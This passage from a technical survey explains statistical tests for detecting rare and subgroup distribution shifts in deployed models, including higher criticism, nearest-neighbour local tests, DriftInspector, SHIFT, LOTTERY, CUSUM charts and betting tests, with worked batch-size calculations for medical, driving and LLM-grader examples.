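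Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, propose tests that need no reference sample, for measurements that are symmetric about zero when nothing has changed, such as the difference in a patient's blood pressure under two treatments. They sort the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and then examine the signs. Without an effect, the signs behave like coin tosses. If a few patients respond strongly to one treatment, too many of the largest differences have the same sign. One test counts how many differences, starting from the largest, are positive before the first negative one. Another calculates the standardised excess of positive signs among the k largest differences and takes the maximum over all k. For normally distributed data, the second test has the same detection boundary as higher criticism, while common tests of the average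 or of symmetry are, in their words, "grossly suboptimal" for sparse changes.

Many inputs fall into categories rather than along a scale. In *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, Donoho and Kipnis (2020) count how often each of N categories occurs in two samples of about the same size. If nothing has changed, each occurrence of a category is equally likely to be in either sample, so an exact binomial test gives each category a p-value. Higher criticism then combines the N p-values. An operator could apply this to the words in users' messages, or to images sorted into thousands of small clusters. Here β describes the share of categories that change, not the share of inputs.

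If all categories are common, r at the boundary is twice what it would be with known frequencies, so changes have to be about 1.4 times as large to be detectable. For example, there might be 10,000 categories with about 100 inputs each, and 40 of the categories might change. At the boundary, each of those 40 has to gain or lose about 19 inputs, compared with 14 if the operator knew the old frequencies.

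The loss of power is much greater for rare categories. If a category never occurs in the reference sample and occurs y times in the batch, its two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^y, so it must occur 11 times for the p-value to fall below 0.001. If the operator knew that the expected number was 0.1, three occurrences would be enough. A category that occurs only once across both samples always has a p-value of 1. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, proves that higher criticism loses power when it includes such categories and regains it when it uses only categories whose total count exceeds a threshold.

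Theoretical critical values can also be wrong if the measurements are correlated or do not follow the assumed distribution. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. The overall p-value was about 0.00005 under the theoretical distribution, but about 0.01 when they estimated it by randomly shuffling the data. The operator of a monitor should also calibrate the whole procedure by shuffling.

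### Local tests in many dimensions

Higher criticism needs a score that distinguishes the changed inputs. If they are unusual only in a combination of features, the operator can look for regions of feature space where the batch is over-represented. The simplest way is to pool the batch with a reference sample of the same size, find the k nearest neighbours of each input and count how many come from the batch. If nothing has changed, this count is distributed roughly like the number of heads in k tosses of a fair coin.

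Suppose each sample has 10,000 inputs, and the 100 changed ones in the batch form a cluster where no others fall. The test examines 20,000 neighbourhoods, so with a Bonferroni correction a p-value must be below 0.0000025. Twenty neighbours that all come from the batch are enough to meet this threshold. A group of about 20 changed inputs is therefore detectable, and for groups this distinct the required batch size grows almost as slowly as 1/ε.

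If the same 100 inputs lie among 1,000 unchanged inputs from each sample, a neighbourhood that covers them all contains 1,100 inputs from the batch and 1,000 from the reference sample. This is 2.2 standard deviations from an even split, below the 4.7 that the correction requires. A local test excludes the noise from distant inputs, but unchanged inputs in the same neighbourhood still add noise.

Regression is another way to look for such places. The operator trains a model to estimate the probability that an input with given features came from the batch, and checks where this probability differs from 1/2. If a new kind of input makes up 1% of the batch, the probability rises to about 0.60 at a point where the density of the new kind is 50 times that of the usual inputs. Kim, Lee and Lei proposed local tests of this kind in 2019. Any regression method can be used, and a good one can pool information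 from distant inputs that share the relevant feature. But the estimates are noisy where data are scarce, and rare groups are often in those regions.

A domain classifier, trained to tell old inputs from new ones, already estimates this probability. Its accuracy is a poor statistic for rare shifts, but the operator can instead count how many of its highest-scoring inputs are new. Suppose the test uses 5,000 held-out inputs from each sample, 50 of the new inputs have changed, and 40 of those 50 are among the 100 highest scores. The other 60 should divide evenly between the two samples, so about 70 of the top 100 would be new. Without a shift, the expected count is 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so the excess is four standard deviations. By comparison, 40 extra correct answers among 10,000 would raise accuracy by only 0.8 standard deviations.

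The operator has to fix the number of top scores in advance or search over several numbers and calibrate the search by shuffling. This search is essentially higher criticism applied to the classifier's scores. The count is also useful only if the classifier has learned what the changed inputs look like. If it learned nothing from the few in its training data, the inputs with the top scores will be an ordinary mixture.

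### A local test on road data

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to road tests of self-driving cars. Two versions of the driving software meet different traffic, so one can appear better simply because its roads were easier. The researchers wanted to find out which situations had become more or less common.

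A neural network converts each recording into 64 numbers. A classifier is then trained to tell the two sets of recordings apart. If its accuracy, after an allowance for chance, is 1 to 10 percentage points above 50%, a local test follows. This test compares the nearest-neighbour counts with those expected from coin tosses, corrects for the number of neighbourhoods, and ranks the significant neighbourhoods by the classifier's average output.

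The team first tried the method on artificial data, with 20,000 numbers in each sample. They replaced 10% of one sample with a narrow cluster of new values. The classifier was right 53.1% of the time, and the local test found the region around the cluster. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and MMD also detected the change, so the local test added only the location of the change.

The main real dataset contains about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of other vehicles cutting in. With the software version held fixed, the classifier distinguished regions with 66.5% accuracy and weeks with about 53%. Between weeks, the local test pointed to more frequent U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary changes to the road. These findings are plausible, but nobody knew the true changes in advance, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would miss one.

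The first step makes rare shifts hard to detect. If 1% of inputs change, the classifier's true accuracy is at most 50.5%, but the local test starts only when accuracy reaches 51%, so more data would not help. The local test would examine such a change only if something else had also changed enough to start it, as happened between weeks.

The method can also set aside neighbourhoods whose points come almost entirely from one sample. This suits the team's purpose of reweighting old recordings to match new traffic, because reweighting cannot make up for missing recordings. But an operator looking for new kinds of input should report these neighbourhoods.

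The choice of features mattered more for the local test than for the classifier. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 10 and 128 numbers per recording instead of 64. The classifier detected a difference every time, with 54% to 56% accuracy. But with 10 numbers, the local test found scattered regions that hardly overlapped with the original ones, and with 128 it found none.

### Broad, faint changes

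A test that concentrates on a small part of the data discards evidence when a change shifts all inputs slightly. For example, raising the scores of 1% of inputs by three standard deviations increases the average score by 0.03 standard deviations, as does raising every score by 0.03. The table gives the approximate batch size needed to detect each change with 80% power, using one-sided tests with a known reference distribution.

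| Test | 1% of inputs move by 3 | All inputs move by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7,000 | 6,900 |
| Outlier count, 5% false-flag rate | 4,200 | 30,000 |
| Outlier count, 0.1% false-flag rate | 760 | 570,000 |
| Higher criticism, modified version | 1,200 | up to 30,000 |

The strict outlier count is the best test for the rare change and by far the worst for the broad one. Higher criticism detects the broad change much better than the outlier count does because its thresholds extend to the middle of the distribution, but it still needs up to about four times as many inputs as a test based on the average. Counting a domain classifier's top scores is also a weak test for broad changes, and the classifier's average score is a better statistic for them.

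Nearest-neighbour tests do worst if k, the number of neighbours, stays fixed. When all inputs move by 0.03 standard deviations, a neighbourhood one standard deviation above the average draws 50.7% of its members from the batch, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. Detecting that difference after correcting for 20,000 neighbourhoods would take about 140,000 neighbours. A larger batch helps only if k grows with it, and a neighbourhood of that size is no longer local.

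An operator who does not know which kind of change to expect can run both a test of averages and a test for rare changes, each at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so that the combined rate is at most 5%. Because of the stricter threshold, the test of averages needs a batch about 27% larger, up from 6,900 to 8,700 for the broad change in the table.

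## Testing subgroups separately

The local tests described so far find the changed region from the inputs alone. Operators often also record attributes such as the scanner, the clinic or the patient's age. If a change is confined to a group defined by one of these attributes, an ordinary test within each group can detect it, as long as the operator corrects for the number of groups tested.

### The price of a longer list

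To detect a change of one standard deviation, comparing averages within the affected group alone requires about 16 group members in each sample. If the group makes up 1% of inputs (ε = 1%), that means a batch of about 1,600, whereas comparing overall averages requires 157,000.

This assumes that the operator knows which group to test. Usually there is only a list of candidates. With 1,000 groups on the list, the Bonferroni correction tests each at 0.005% instead of 5%, which raises the critical value from 1.960 to 4.056. The number of members needed in each sample becomes

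2 × (4.056 + 0.842)² = 48,

or a batch of about 4,800. Searching a thousand groups therefore triples the batch, which is still about one-thirtieth of what the overall average needs.

| Groups tested | Critical value | Group members per sample | Batch at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 37 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 48 | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 58 | 5,800 |
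| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 79 | 7,900 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of groups adds about 11 to the number of members needed, and each doubling adds about three, so this number grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. This follows from the shape of the bell curve, since the chance that an unchanged group exceeds a critical value z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). To keep the total chance of a false alarm over K groups at 5%, the chance for each group has to fall in proportion to 1/K, so z² has to grow by about 2 ln K. The number of members needed grows roughly in line with z².

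These figures are normal approximations. With 1,000 groups, a t-test needs about 53 members instead of 48 because it also estimates the spread from the data.

If the changed group makes up more than about a third of inputs, testing the overall average detects the change with a smaller batch than searching 1,000 groups does. The operator can cover this case by adding the whole population to the list as one more group.

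A greater risk is that the group that changed is not on the list of groups to test. Suppose one scanner supplies 1% of images and belongs to a hospital that supplies 5%, and the operator records only the hospital. If the average for the scanner's images shifts by one standard deviation, the hospital's average shifts by a fifth of that. The test then needs 25 times as many images from the group being tested, or 1,200 from the hospital in each sample, which requires a batch of 24,000.

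### Drawing up the list

The operator can name groups in advance, have a computer generate combinations of recorded attributes, or let an algorithm group similar inputs. Named groups are easy to explain and keep the list short. Combinations can reveal a failure that affects, say, only older patients on one type of scanner, but their number grows quickly. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for medical imaging, limits this growth with settings for the minimum group size and the maximum number of attributes per combination.

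The operator can sometimes calculate the minimum group size directly. Suppose the operator uses Fisher's exact test to compare the model's accuracy on reference and recent cases in each of 1,000 groups. With eight cases in each sample, even if the model got every reference case right and every recent case wrong, the p-value would be 0.00016, above the corrected threshold of 0.00005. With nine cases in each, the same result would fall just below the threshold. Smaller groups cannot trigger an alarm and only make the correction stricter for the others, so the operator should drop them before looking at any results.

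The choice of comparison group also matters. The toolbox compares women under 25, for example, with people who are neither women nor under 25, which avoids testing every pair of groups against each other. That suits an audit of a single dataset, but an operator looking for a shift should compare the group's new data with the same group's data in the reference sample, because the model may always have done worse on that group.

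Groups such as "women", "women under 36" and "women under 36 in the private sector" overlap, so their test results tend to rise and fall together. Bonferroni still limits false alarms in this case, but it is stricter than necessary. A shuffling test can account for the overlap. The operator records the largest statistic over all groups in each random split and sets the alarm threshold at the value that this maximum exceeds in 5% of splits. Sutariya and Petersen instead use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which relaxes the threshold after each significant group. This can add further groups to an alarm, but the first group still has to meet the ordinary Bonferroni threshold.

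Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Among 1,000 unchanged groups, about 50 will look significant at the 5% level, and testing the most striking one on the same data will almost certainly give a significant result. One remedy is to choose a group using half of the data and test it on the other half, which requires no correction for multiple comparisons.

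Splitting the data also reduces power. With 16 members in the half used for searching, a group that has shifted by one standard deviation will have the largest statistic among 1,000 groups in only slightly more than a quarter of cases. To reach 80% power overall with equal halves, the operator needs roughly 77 members in total, compared with 48 for Bonferroni on all the data. Bonferroni therefore usually needs fewer members when the list of groups is fixed. Fresh data become necessary when an algorithm has shaped the group to fit the data, because no one can then count how many groups it effectively tried.

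### DriftInspector

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) presents DriftInspector, an early system for monitoring thousands of groups at once. It is designed for labelled data and works in four steps.

1. During training, it describes each case by attributes such as "age under 36" or "private sector" and lists every combination that covers at least a set share of the training data, 1% in the experiments.
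2. After deployment, it calculates the model's accuracy for every group on the list, in a reference window and in a window of recent cases.
3. For each group, it divides the difference between the two accuracies by an estimate of its standard error, which gives a statistic t.
4. It raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 in any group, and ranks the groups by t.

The team tested it on census records, from which the model predicts income, and on photographs of celebrities. The 1% limit produced 192,099 groups for the census data and 26,597 for the photographs. In each experiment with drift, they picked one group at random and altered some of its members, flipping the labels in the census data and blurring the photographs. The alterations began a third of the way through the 30 batches and reached full strength two-thirds of the way through.

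Across groups of all sizes, DriftInspector missed an average of 14.6% of the changes in the census data and 1.8% in the photographs, with false-alarm rates of 1.6% and zero. DDM, the strongest of seven detectors that monitor the overall error rate, missed 25.3% and 12.1%. These seven detectors were also nearly perfect when the altered group made up at least 10% of the data, so DriftInspector's advantage came from smaller groups.

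Drift in the smallest groups remained hard to detect. A window of five census batches holds about 4,070 people, so a 1% group has about 41 members in it. If accuracy in that group fell from 95% to 50%, t would be about 5, and DriftInspector would detect the drop only about half the time.

Giobergia and de Alfaro chose the threshold of 5 because it best separated drift from no drift for small groups in the census data, not as a formal correction for multiple testing. It is close to the Bonferroni threshold, which by the normal approximation would be 5.15 for the census groups and 4.77 for the photographs. This helps explain the low false-alarm rates, but an operator with a much longer list of groups, or much smaller groups, could not rely on the same threshold.

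Overlap between groups also makes the ranking harder to interpret. In one experiment, the altered group made up 7.5% of the photographs but ranked 17th, and many of the groups above it were narrower versions of the same group. After the team removed narrower groups that added little to t, the altered group rose to second. Such an alarm shows roughly where the shift is, but someone still has to work out which attributes matter.

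### SHIFT

SHIFT, a more recent method from Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, learns the affected group from the data. The operator first sets the smallest group size that matters and the largest tolerable fall in performance. The test then checks whether performance has fallen by more than that amount in any group above that size. Like DriftInspector, SHIFT needs labels from both periods.

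SHIFT separates two reasons why a model may do worse in a group A. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected error on input x in the reference period and Z₁(x) its expected error in deployment. Let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the inputs of the two periods. The rise in the error rate is

E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] + (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]).

The first term is the effect of a concept change, since it compares errors on the same inputs. The second is the effect of a different mix of inputs within the group. SHIFT tests them separately, in these steps:

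1. It splits the data from both periods in half.
2. On one half, it trains models to estimate Z₀ and Z₁.
3. For concept change, it forms a candidate group from all inputs for which the estimated rise, Z₁ − Z₀, exceeds the tolerance. For a change in the mix of inputs, it searches over a grid of possible groups.
4. On the other half, it tests whether performance in the candidate group really fell by more than the tolerance, with a correction for errors in the trained models.
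5. If the test detects a fall, a second stage looks for variables that could explain it.

In simulations with ten variables and 8,000 cases from each period, the team changed the data only where one variable took extreme values. SHIFT detected the concept change in 56% of runs (confidence interval 42% to 70%), and MMD detected it in 6%. For the change in inputs, the detection rates were 94% for SHIFT and 46% for MMD. The paper reports 25 runs, but a rate of 94% is impossible with 25 runs and would be possible with 50.

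A model trained at an academic hospital to predict whether patients would return unexpectedly was 6.1 percentage points less accurate at a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. SHIFT found that accuracy had fallen by 15.4 points in a group making up 41.8% of the patients there. The second stage pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the team discovered that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the team corrected the extraction, the test for a change in the mix of inputs was no longer significant.

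That is a convincing diagnosis, but the group was far from rare. In the other main example, a model predicting public health insurance in Nebraska and then Louisiana, the group made up 50.6% of the new data. The minimum group size in the simulations was 5%. With 8,000 cases per period and half used for training, a 1% group would provide only about 40 training cases per period to learn its boundaries from.

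SHIFT tests whether any sufficiently large group has got worse by more than the tolerance, and it controls the false-alarm rate for that claim. This guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as the samples grow, and it doesn't cover the group's exact boundaries. DriftInspector names specific groups but doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, and a significant t can reflect a fall in performance too small to matter. An operator with a fixed list of groups could get both a named group and a controlled false-alarm rate by replacing the threshold of 5 with one obtained by shuffling.

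SHIFT's second stage keeps a variable on its list of possible explanations when the test fails to reject it. If the true explanation was among the candidates and there is enough data, the list will omit it at most 5% of the time. With little data, the test rejects very few variables, so irrelevant ones stay on the list too.

### Most clinical subgroups are too small

Detecting a large change requires 16 or 48 members. In two audits from 2026, the differences that mattered were smaller.

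In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated patients for 16 disease-prediction tasks and grouped them by 15 attributes, such as income, race and insurance, and by three combinations of attributes. They measured the largest gap between groups in either sensitivity or the false-positive rate. They report that detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, but the median group had 308. Of the 78 groups, 54 had fewer than 500 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

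Their power table is not quite consistent with the text. It gives 73% power at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, so 80% power would require about 9,500. Another column lists the smallest detectable gap at 8,000 patients as 0.016. If that were right, 8,000 patients would be far more than enough to detect a gap of 0.05. This may be because the power figures count all patients, of whom only those with the disease determine sensitivity, while the smallest detectable gaps are calculated as if every patient had the disease.

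The formula for two proportions gives an answer similar to the one in the text. If the rate is around 30%, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 1,300 patients with the disease in each group. In the simulated tasks, 17% to 38% of patients had the disease, so each group would need about 3,500 to 7,800 patients in total. The same calculation applies to one group at two times, so detecting a five-point fall in sensitivity would take that many patients from the group in each period.

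Roy and colleagues also compared each attribute's observed gap with the smallest gap detectable in its least common group. In 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was below that minimum. For age, the gap of 0.113 was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the minimum was 0.329, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the model treats age groups equally. The minimum is not a reliable guide to every test. The gap for disability was about half its minimum, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases, which would be unlikely if the test had low power. The significance test pooled three simulated cohorts, which may partly explain this discrepancy.

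The same shortage of cases arose in a study of real patients. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict death in hospital, looking for differences in AUC within 158 groups among some 50,000 intensive-care admissions. The study tested for differences between the models rather than for distribution shift.

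| Type of group | Share with adequate power |
|---|---|
| One attribute | 75.0% |
| Two attributes combined | 31.3% |
| Three attributes combined | 0% |

Of the 156 groups for which power could be calculated, 57 had enough patients. The group with the highest score on the study's index, heart patients aged 80 or over, had 581 patients, which was too few. Even a group of 4,106 patients under 40 with no other recorded illnesses lacked power, probably because too few of them died to estimate the AUC precisely.

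Small groups can produce false findings as well as missed ones. In Adu Bonsu's simulations with 25 patients per group and no difference between the models, the procedure reported a difference in 60.6% of runs. The usual large-sample formula predicted 29.2%, and the two rates agreed more closely from about 200 patients upward. The ranking of the real groups on one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with the size of their gaps on another part. A monitor that always investigates the top-ranked groups would therefore often be investigating chance variation.

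Given these numbers, an operator can merge related groups, accept that only larger changes are detectable, or collect more data. Merging helps only if the groups change together. Otherwise it dilutes the change, as in the example of the scanner and its hospital.

### Groups that no one recorded

Many operators lack the attribute data needed to form groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved by the FDA, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% with socioeconomic information and fewer than 19% with results by age. Even detailed records may omit features that affect the model's output, such as a pacemaker visible in the image.

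In their study of enlarged hearts, Bissoto and colleagues therefore let an algorithm form the groups. A network trained on ordinary photographs turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The algorithm sorted the validation images into 15 clusters by their embeddings and the model's predictions. The team assigned separate test images to these clusters and compared the model's performance on each cluster with that on all other images, using a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 clusters. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across groups based on recorded attributes.

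Part of this wider range arises because the algorithm also used the model's predictions to form clusters, so it grouped together many images that the model had classified as positive. In that cluster, the model had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, and its accuracy was 61%, about the same as the share of images that showed an enlarged heart. An operator can learn from this cluster that positive predictions are often wrong, but not that a particular kind of patient is at risk. Another cluster on which the model performed poorly was more informative, because many of its X-rays showed pacemakers.

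Several clusters had no clear explanation. Two of them had similar recorded characteristics, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. A monitor can still use such clusters, since a statistical test requires only a fixed rule for who belongs to each one. But a doctor would have to look at the images in a cluster to find out what they have in common.

The study was a single audit, but an operator could monitor for shifts by forming clusters on reference data, assigning each new input to the nearest one, and testing every cluster for changes in its share of inputs, its measurements or, if labels are available, the model's accuracy on it. Clusters from a network trained on medical images differed from the first set and included one of older patients. Using both sets would raise the number of groups from 15 to 30 and the required group size from about 29 to 32 members,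 so there is little reason to use only one. With either set, the algorithm would assign a new kind of input to an existing cluster, so the operator should also count outliers.

### A few recent cases against a large reference

The reference sample may contain thousands of members of the group the operator has picked out, and the batch only a handful. Methods that train a classifier to separate old from new inputs do badly here because they use some of the few new cases for training. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning only from the reference sample, in four steps.

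1. They split the reference sample into three parts. From the first, they build several scores for how unusual an input is, such as its distance from the average or from its nearest neighbours, along with measures of similarity to selected reference inputs.
2. With the second part, they put the scores on a common scale and give more weight to those that are stable in unchanged data but respond to small artificial changes.
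3. They average each score over the new cases, square the averages and add them up with these weights.
4. They mix the new cases with the third part, draw random sets of the same size as the batch, and check whether the actual batch has an unusually high total.

The last step keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its limit for any number of cases, as long as the cases are independent. This guarantee is stronger than SHIFT's, but LOTTERY tests a simpler question, which is whether the inputs differ at all, not whether the difference is harmful.

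Given 100 reference photographs and two images altered to fool a classifier, LOTTERY detected the alteration 81% of the time. The next best method did so about 15% of the time. On artificial data with a subtler change, LOTTERY needed 50 cases and 4,000 reference points to reach 82%. With the same 50 cases but only 100 reference points, it detected the change 8% of the time, less often than the best older method.

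In all these experiments, every new case came from the changed distribution. If only 1% of inputs have changed, a batch of 50 contains no changed inputs about 60% of the time. LOTTERY is therefore useful for rare shifts only after the operator separates out the rare group, for example by taking the last 20 images from one scanner.

Testing many groups this way again requires a stricter significance threshold for each one. With two new cases and 100 held-out reference cases, there are only 5,151 possible pairs, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.0002. That is low enough when testing a single group, but testing 1,000 groups requires 0.00005 for each. Larger groups have enough possible sets to reach that threshold, but the operator has to draw at least 19,999 of them for each group, because with fewer draws even the most extreme batch could not reach it.

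## Pooling data over time and separating harmless shifts

An operator whose groups are too small can wait for more data, but the model keeps failing in the meantime. The table converts batch sizes into delays for a service that receives 2,000 inputs a day, assuming 1% of them change by one standard deviation.

| Test | Batch | Days to collect | Changed inputs processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within the known group | 1,600 | 0.8 | 16 |
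| Averages within 1,000 candidate groups | 4,800 | 2.4 | 48 |
| Overall average | 157,000 | 79 | 1,570 |

If the model's accuracy on the changed inputs has fallen to 50%, the model makes about 8 errors on them by the end of the first batch and about 785 by the end of the last.

These delays assume that the batch begins on the day of the change. If the operator tests consecutive 79-day batches and the change comes halfway through one, that batch's average moves by only half as much, and the power falls from 80% to about 29%. The next batch is not complete until 118 days after the change. Testing the most recent 79 days of data every morning avoids this problem but creates another.

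### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test. If an operator tests a fresh batch every day and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 95% after two months. If the operator instead adds each day's data to a growing pool, the tests share data, so the chance rises more slowly. It is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely.

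*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect on a monitor for language models. Many companies use one language model to grade the answers of another, so a change in the grader can look like a change in the product. Li had the grader repeatedly re-score a fixed set of 200 answers that people had rated. A test at the 5% significance level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed on one dataset and 67% on another, even though each stream had only about 240 re-scores.

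A Bonferroni correction for a year of daily tests would lower the threshold for each test to about 0.014%. The required batch would grow by a factor of 2.8, to about 43 members for a known group and 430,000 inputs for the overall average. The guarantee would also cover only that year.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have dealt with the same problem for decades using control charts, which plot a statistic over time with limits for its normal range. Hospitals already use these charts to monitor quality of care, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends them for medical AI. A Shewhart chart tests each point separately, which suits large, isolated errors. An exponentially weighted moving average combines old and recent inputs, giving recent ones more weight, so small changes that persist can add up.

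The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also adds up evidence, but it starts again from zero whenever the evidence favours no change. For a rise of d standard deviations in a measurement x with a normal average of zero, the operator calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + d(xₜ − d/2))

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold b. The added term is the log-likelihood ratio of the changed distribution to the normal one. On average this term is negative before the change and positive after it, as the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains. S therefore stays near zero until the change and then climbs.

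A chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so a single false-alarm probability is of little use. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his alternative, which is to fix the average time to a false alarm and then minimise the worst-case expected delay. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average time to a false alarm under CUSUM grows like e^b, while the delay is about b divided by the information per input. That information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. Together these give

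delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm)/information per input.

According to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can improve on this rate when false alarms are very rare.

If a known group shifts by one standard deviation, each member provides d²/2 = 0.5 units of information. The group supplies 20 inputs a day, so one false alarm a year is one per 7,300 members. The formula gives a detection delay of 8.9/0.5, or about 18 members. A closer approximation gives 14, which arrive within a day. If the operator runs 1,000 such charts and still wants only one false alarm a year overall, the delay rises to about 28 members.

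If the operator instead monitors the overall average, which moves by only 0.01, each input provides 0.00005 units. The formula then gives a delay of 270,000 inputs, but it is inaccurate when the delay is a large part of the time between false alarms. The closer approximation gives about 55,000 inputs, or 27 days, during which the model processes about 550 changed inputs. That is much sooner than 79 days, though these are average delays and the calculation assumes the operator knows the old average exactly.

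That assumption matters for CUSUM because S climbs even when nothing has changed if the operator's estimate of the old average is too low by more than d/2. For the overall average, d/2 is 0.005. A reference sample of 10,000 gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.01, so the estimate will be too low by more than 0.005 about 31% of the time. For the known group, d/2 is 0.5, and an error that large is very unlikely even with only 100 reference members.

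Feng and colleagues simulated control charts for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. One patient arrived at each time point, and the relationship between inputs and outcome changed for every patient at time 30. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm at time 35, five time points later. If the change had affected one patient in a hundred, it would have taken about 500 patients to see five affected ones.

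### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

Operators who want to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, can use a betting test. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new input before seeing it, at odds that give no expected profit if nothing has changed. When nothing has changed, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check after every input and raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

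Li's betting test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams, below its limit of 10%. But it is still necessary to look within groups. In a related experiment where answers got worse on one of six topics, a betting test on the pooled scores never detected the change, while separate tests for each topic detected it with the same number of labels.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, present a recent betting test for unlabelled inputs. A fixed function gives each input a score, such as the uncertainty of a classifier. Let p be the share of reference scores at or below the new score. If nothing has changed, p averages about 1/2. The gambler chooses a bet η between −1 and 1, and the new input multiplies the wealth by

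1 + κ(η(p − 1/2) − |η|w),

where κ is a scaling constant and w allows for errors in the reference sample. Without w, the gambler could get rich by betting on those errors.

Earlier versions adapted slowly to late shifts because the gambler lost money during the long normal period and had to win it back. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many strategies, each of which holds cash until its own start time, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the length of the normal period, and they prove that no method with this kind of false-alarm guarantee can avoid such growth. On artificial data and on photographs with added corruption, their test detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier betting tests when 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs preceded the shift.

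The allowance w limits what this test can find in a small group. In its simplest form, w is √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) for m reference inputs, where δ is the probability that the allowance is too small. With 10,000 reference inputs and δ = 5%, w is 0.0136. If 1% of scores move up by one standard deviation, the average of p rises by only 0.0026, so every bet loses money on average however long the monitor runs. The reference sample would need more than 270,000 inputs before the bets could make money on average. With 10,000 reference inputs, even changed inputs that scored higher than the whole reference sample would have to make up at least 2.7% of inputs for the bets to make money on average. Narrower allowances exist and would help somewhat.

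Within the known group, the average of p rises by 0.26. This exceeds the allowance of 0.136 for a reference sample with only 100 group members, so the gambler can profit from the same change.

### The limit set by harmless drift

All these methods ask whether anything has changed, and in a working service something usually has. Suppose that differences in staff, weather and patient mix move the overall average from one period to the next by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, without affecting the model's accuracy. The rare change moves the average by 0.01. With n inputs in each sample, the difference between two normal periods has a variance of

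0.02² + 2/n.

More data shrinks only the second term. In the table, the ordinary test allows only for sampling variation, while the adjusted test also allows for the drift and so keeps its false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Inputs in each sample | False alarms, ordinary test | Power against the rare change, adjusted test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 7% |
| 157,000 | 73% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 89% | 8% |

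At the batch size that was supposed to give 80% power, the ordinary test detects a shift in 73% of harmless comparisons. The adjusted test's power to detect the rare change stays at 8% even with unlimited data. For that test to reach 80% power, the change would have to move the average by 0.056, which means affecting 5.6% of inputs instead of 1%.

Sequential methods have the same limit. If the average rises harmlessly by 0.02 and stays there, the CUSUM chart for the overall average raises an alarm after about 12 days. Betting tests limit false alarms only while the distribution stays exactly the same. Dolin and colleagues note that many of these tests assume the order of the inputs carries no information, which is doubtful in hospitals, where patients from the same period, site or treatment are similar.

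This limit applies to the overall average, but other statistics can have a better ratio of signal to drift. If ordinary drift also moves the known group's average by 0.02 standard deviations, a change of one standard deviation within the group is fifty times as large. The operator can also compare the group with all other inputs from the same period, which cancels any drift they share.

### Thresholds from past variation

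The simplest response is to measure how much normal periods differ from one another and set the threshold accordingly. Feng and colleagues use the standard quality-control terms, calling predictable variation "common-cause variation" and an unexpected change in the system "special-cause variation."

This takes a long record, because ranking a new period against past ones can give a p-value of 5% only if there are at least 19 normal periods to compare with. If each contains 157,000 inputs, they span just over four years. With 10,000 inputs each, they span only 95 days, but 95 days of summer data give little information about how much winter differs. One odd period can also distort the threshold, as happened with the Trendyol data. And if the model was already failing on a small group in some of the "normal" periods, that failure will count as normal.

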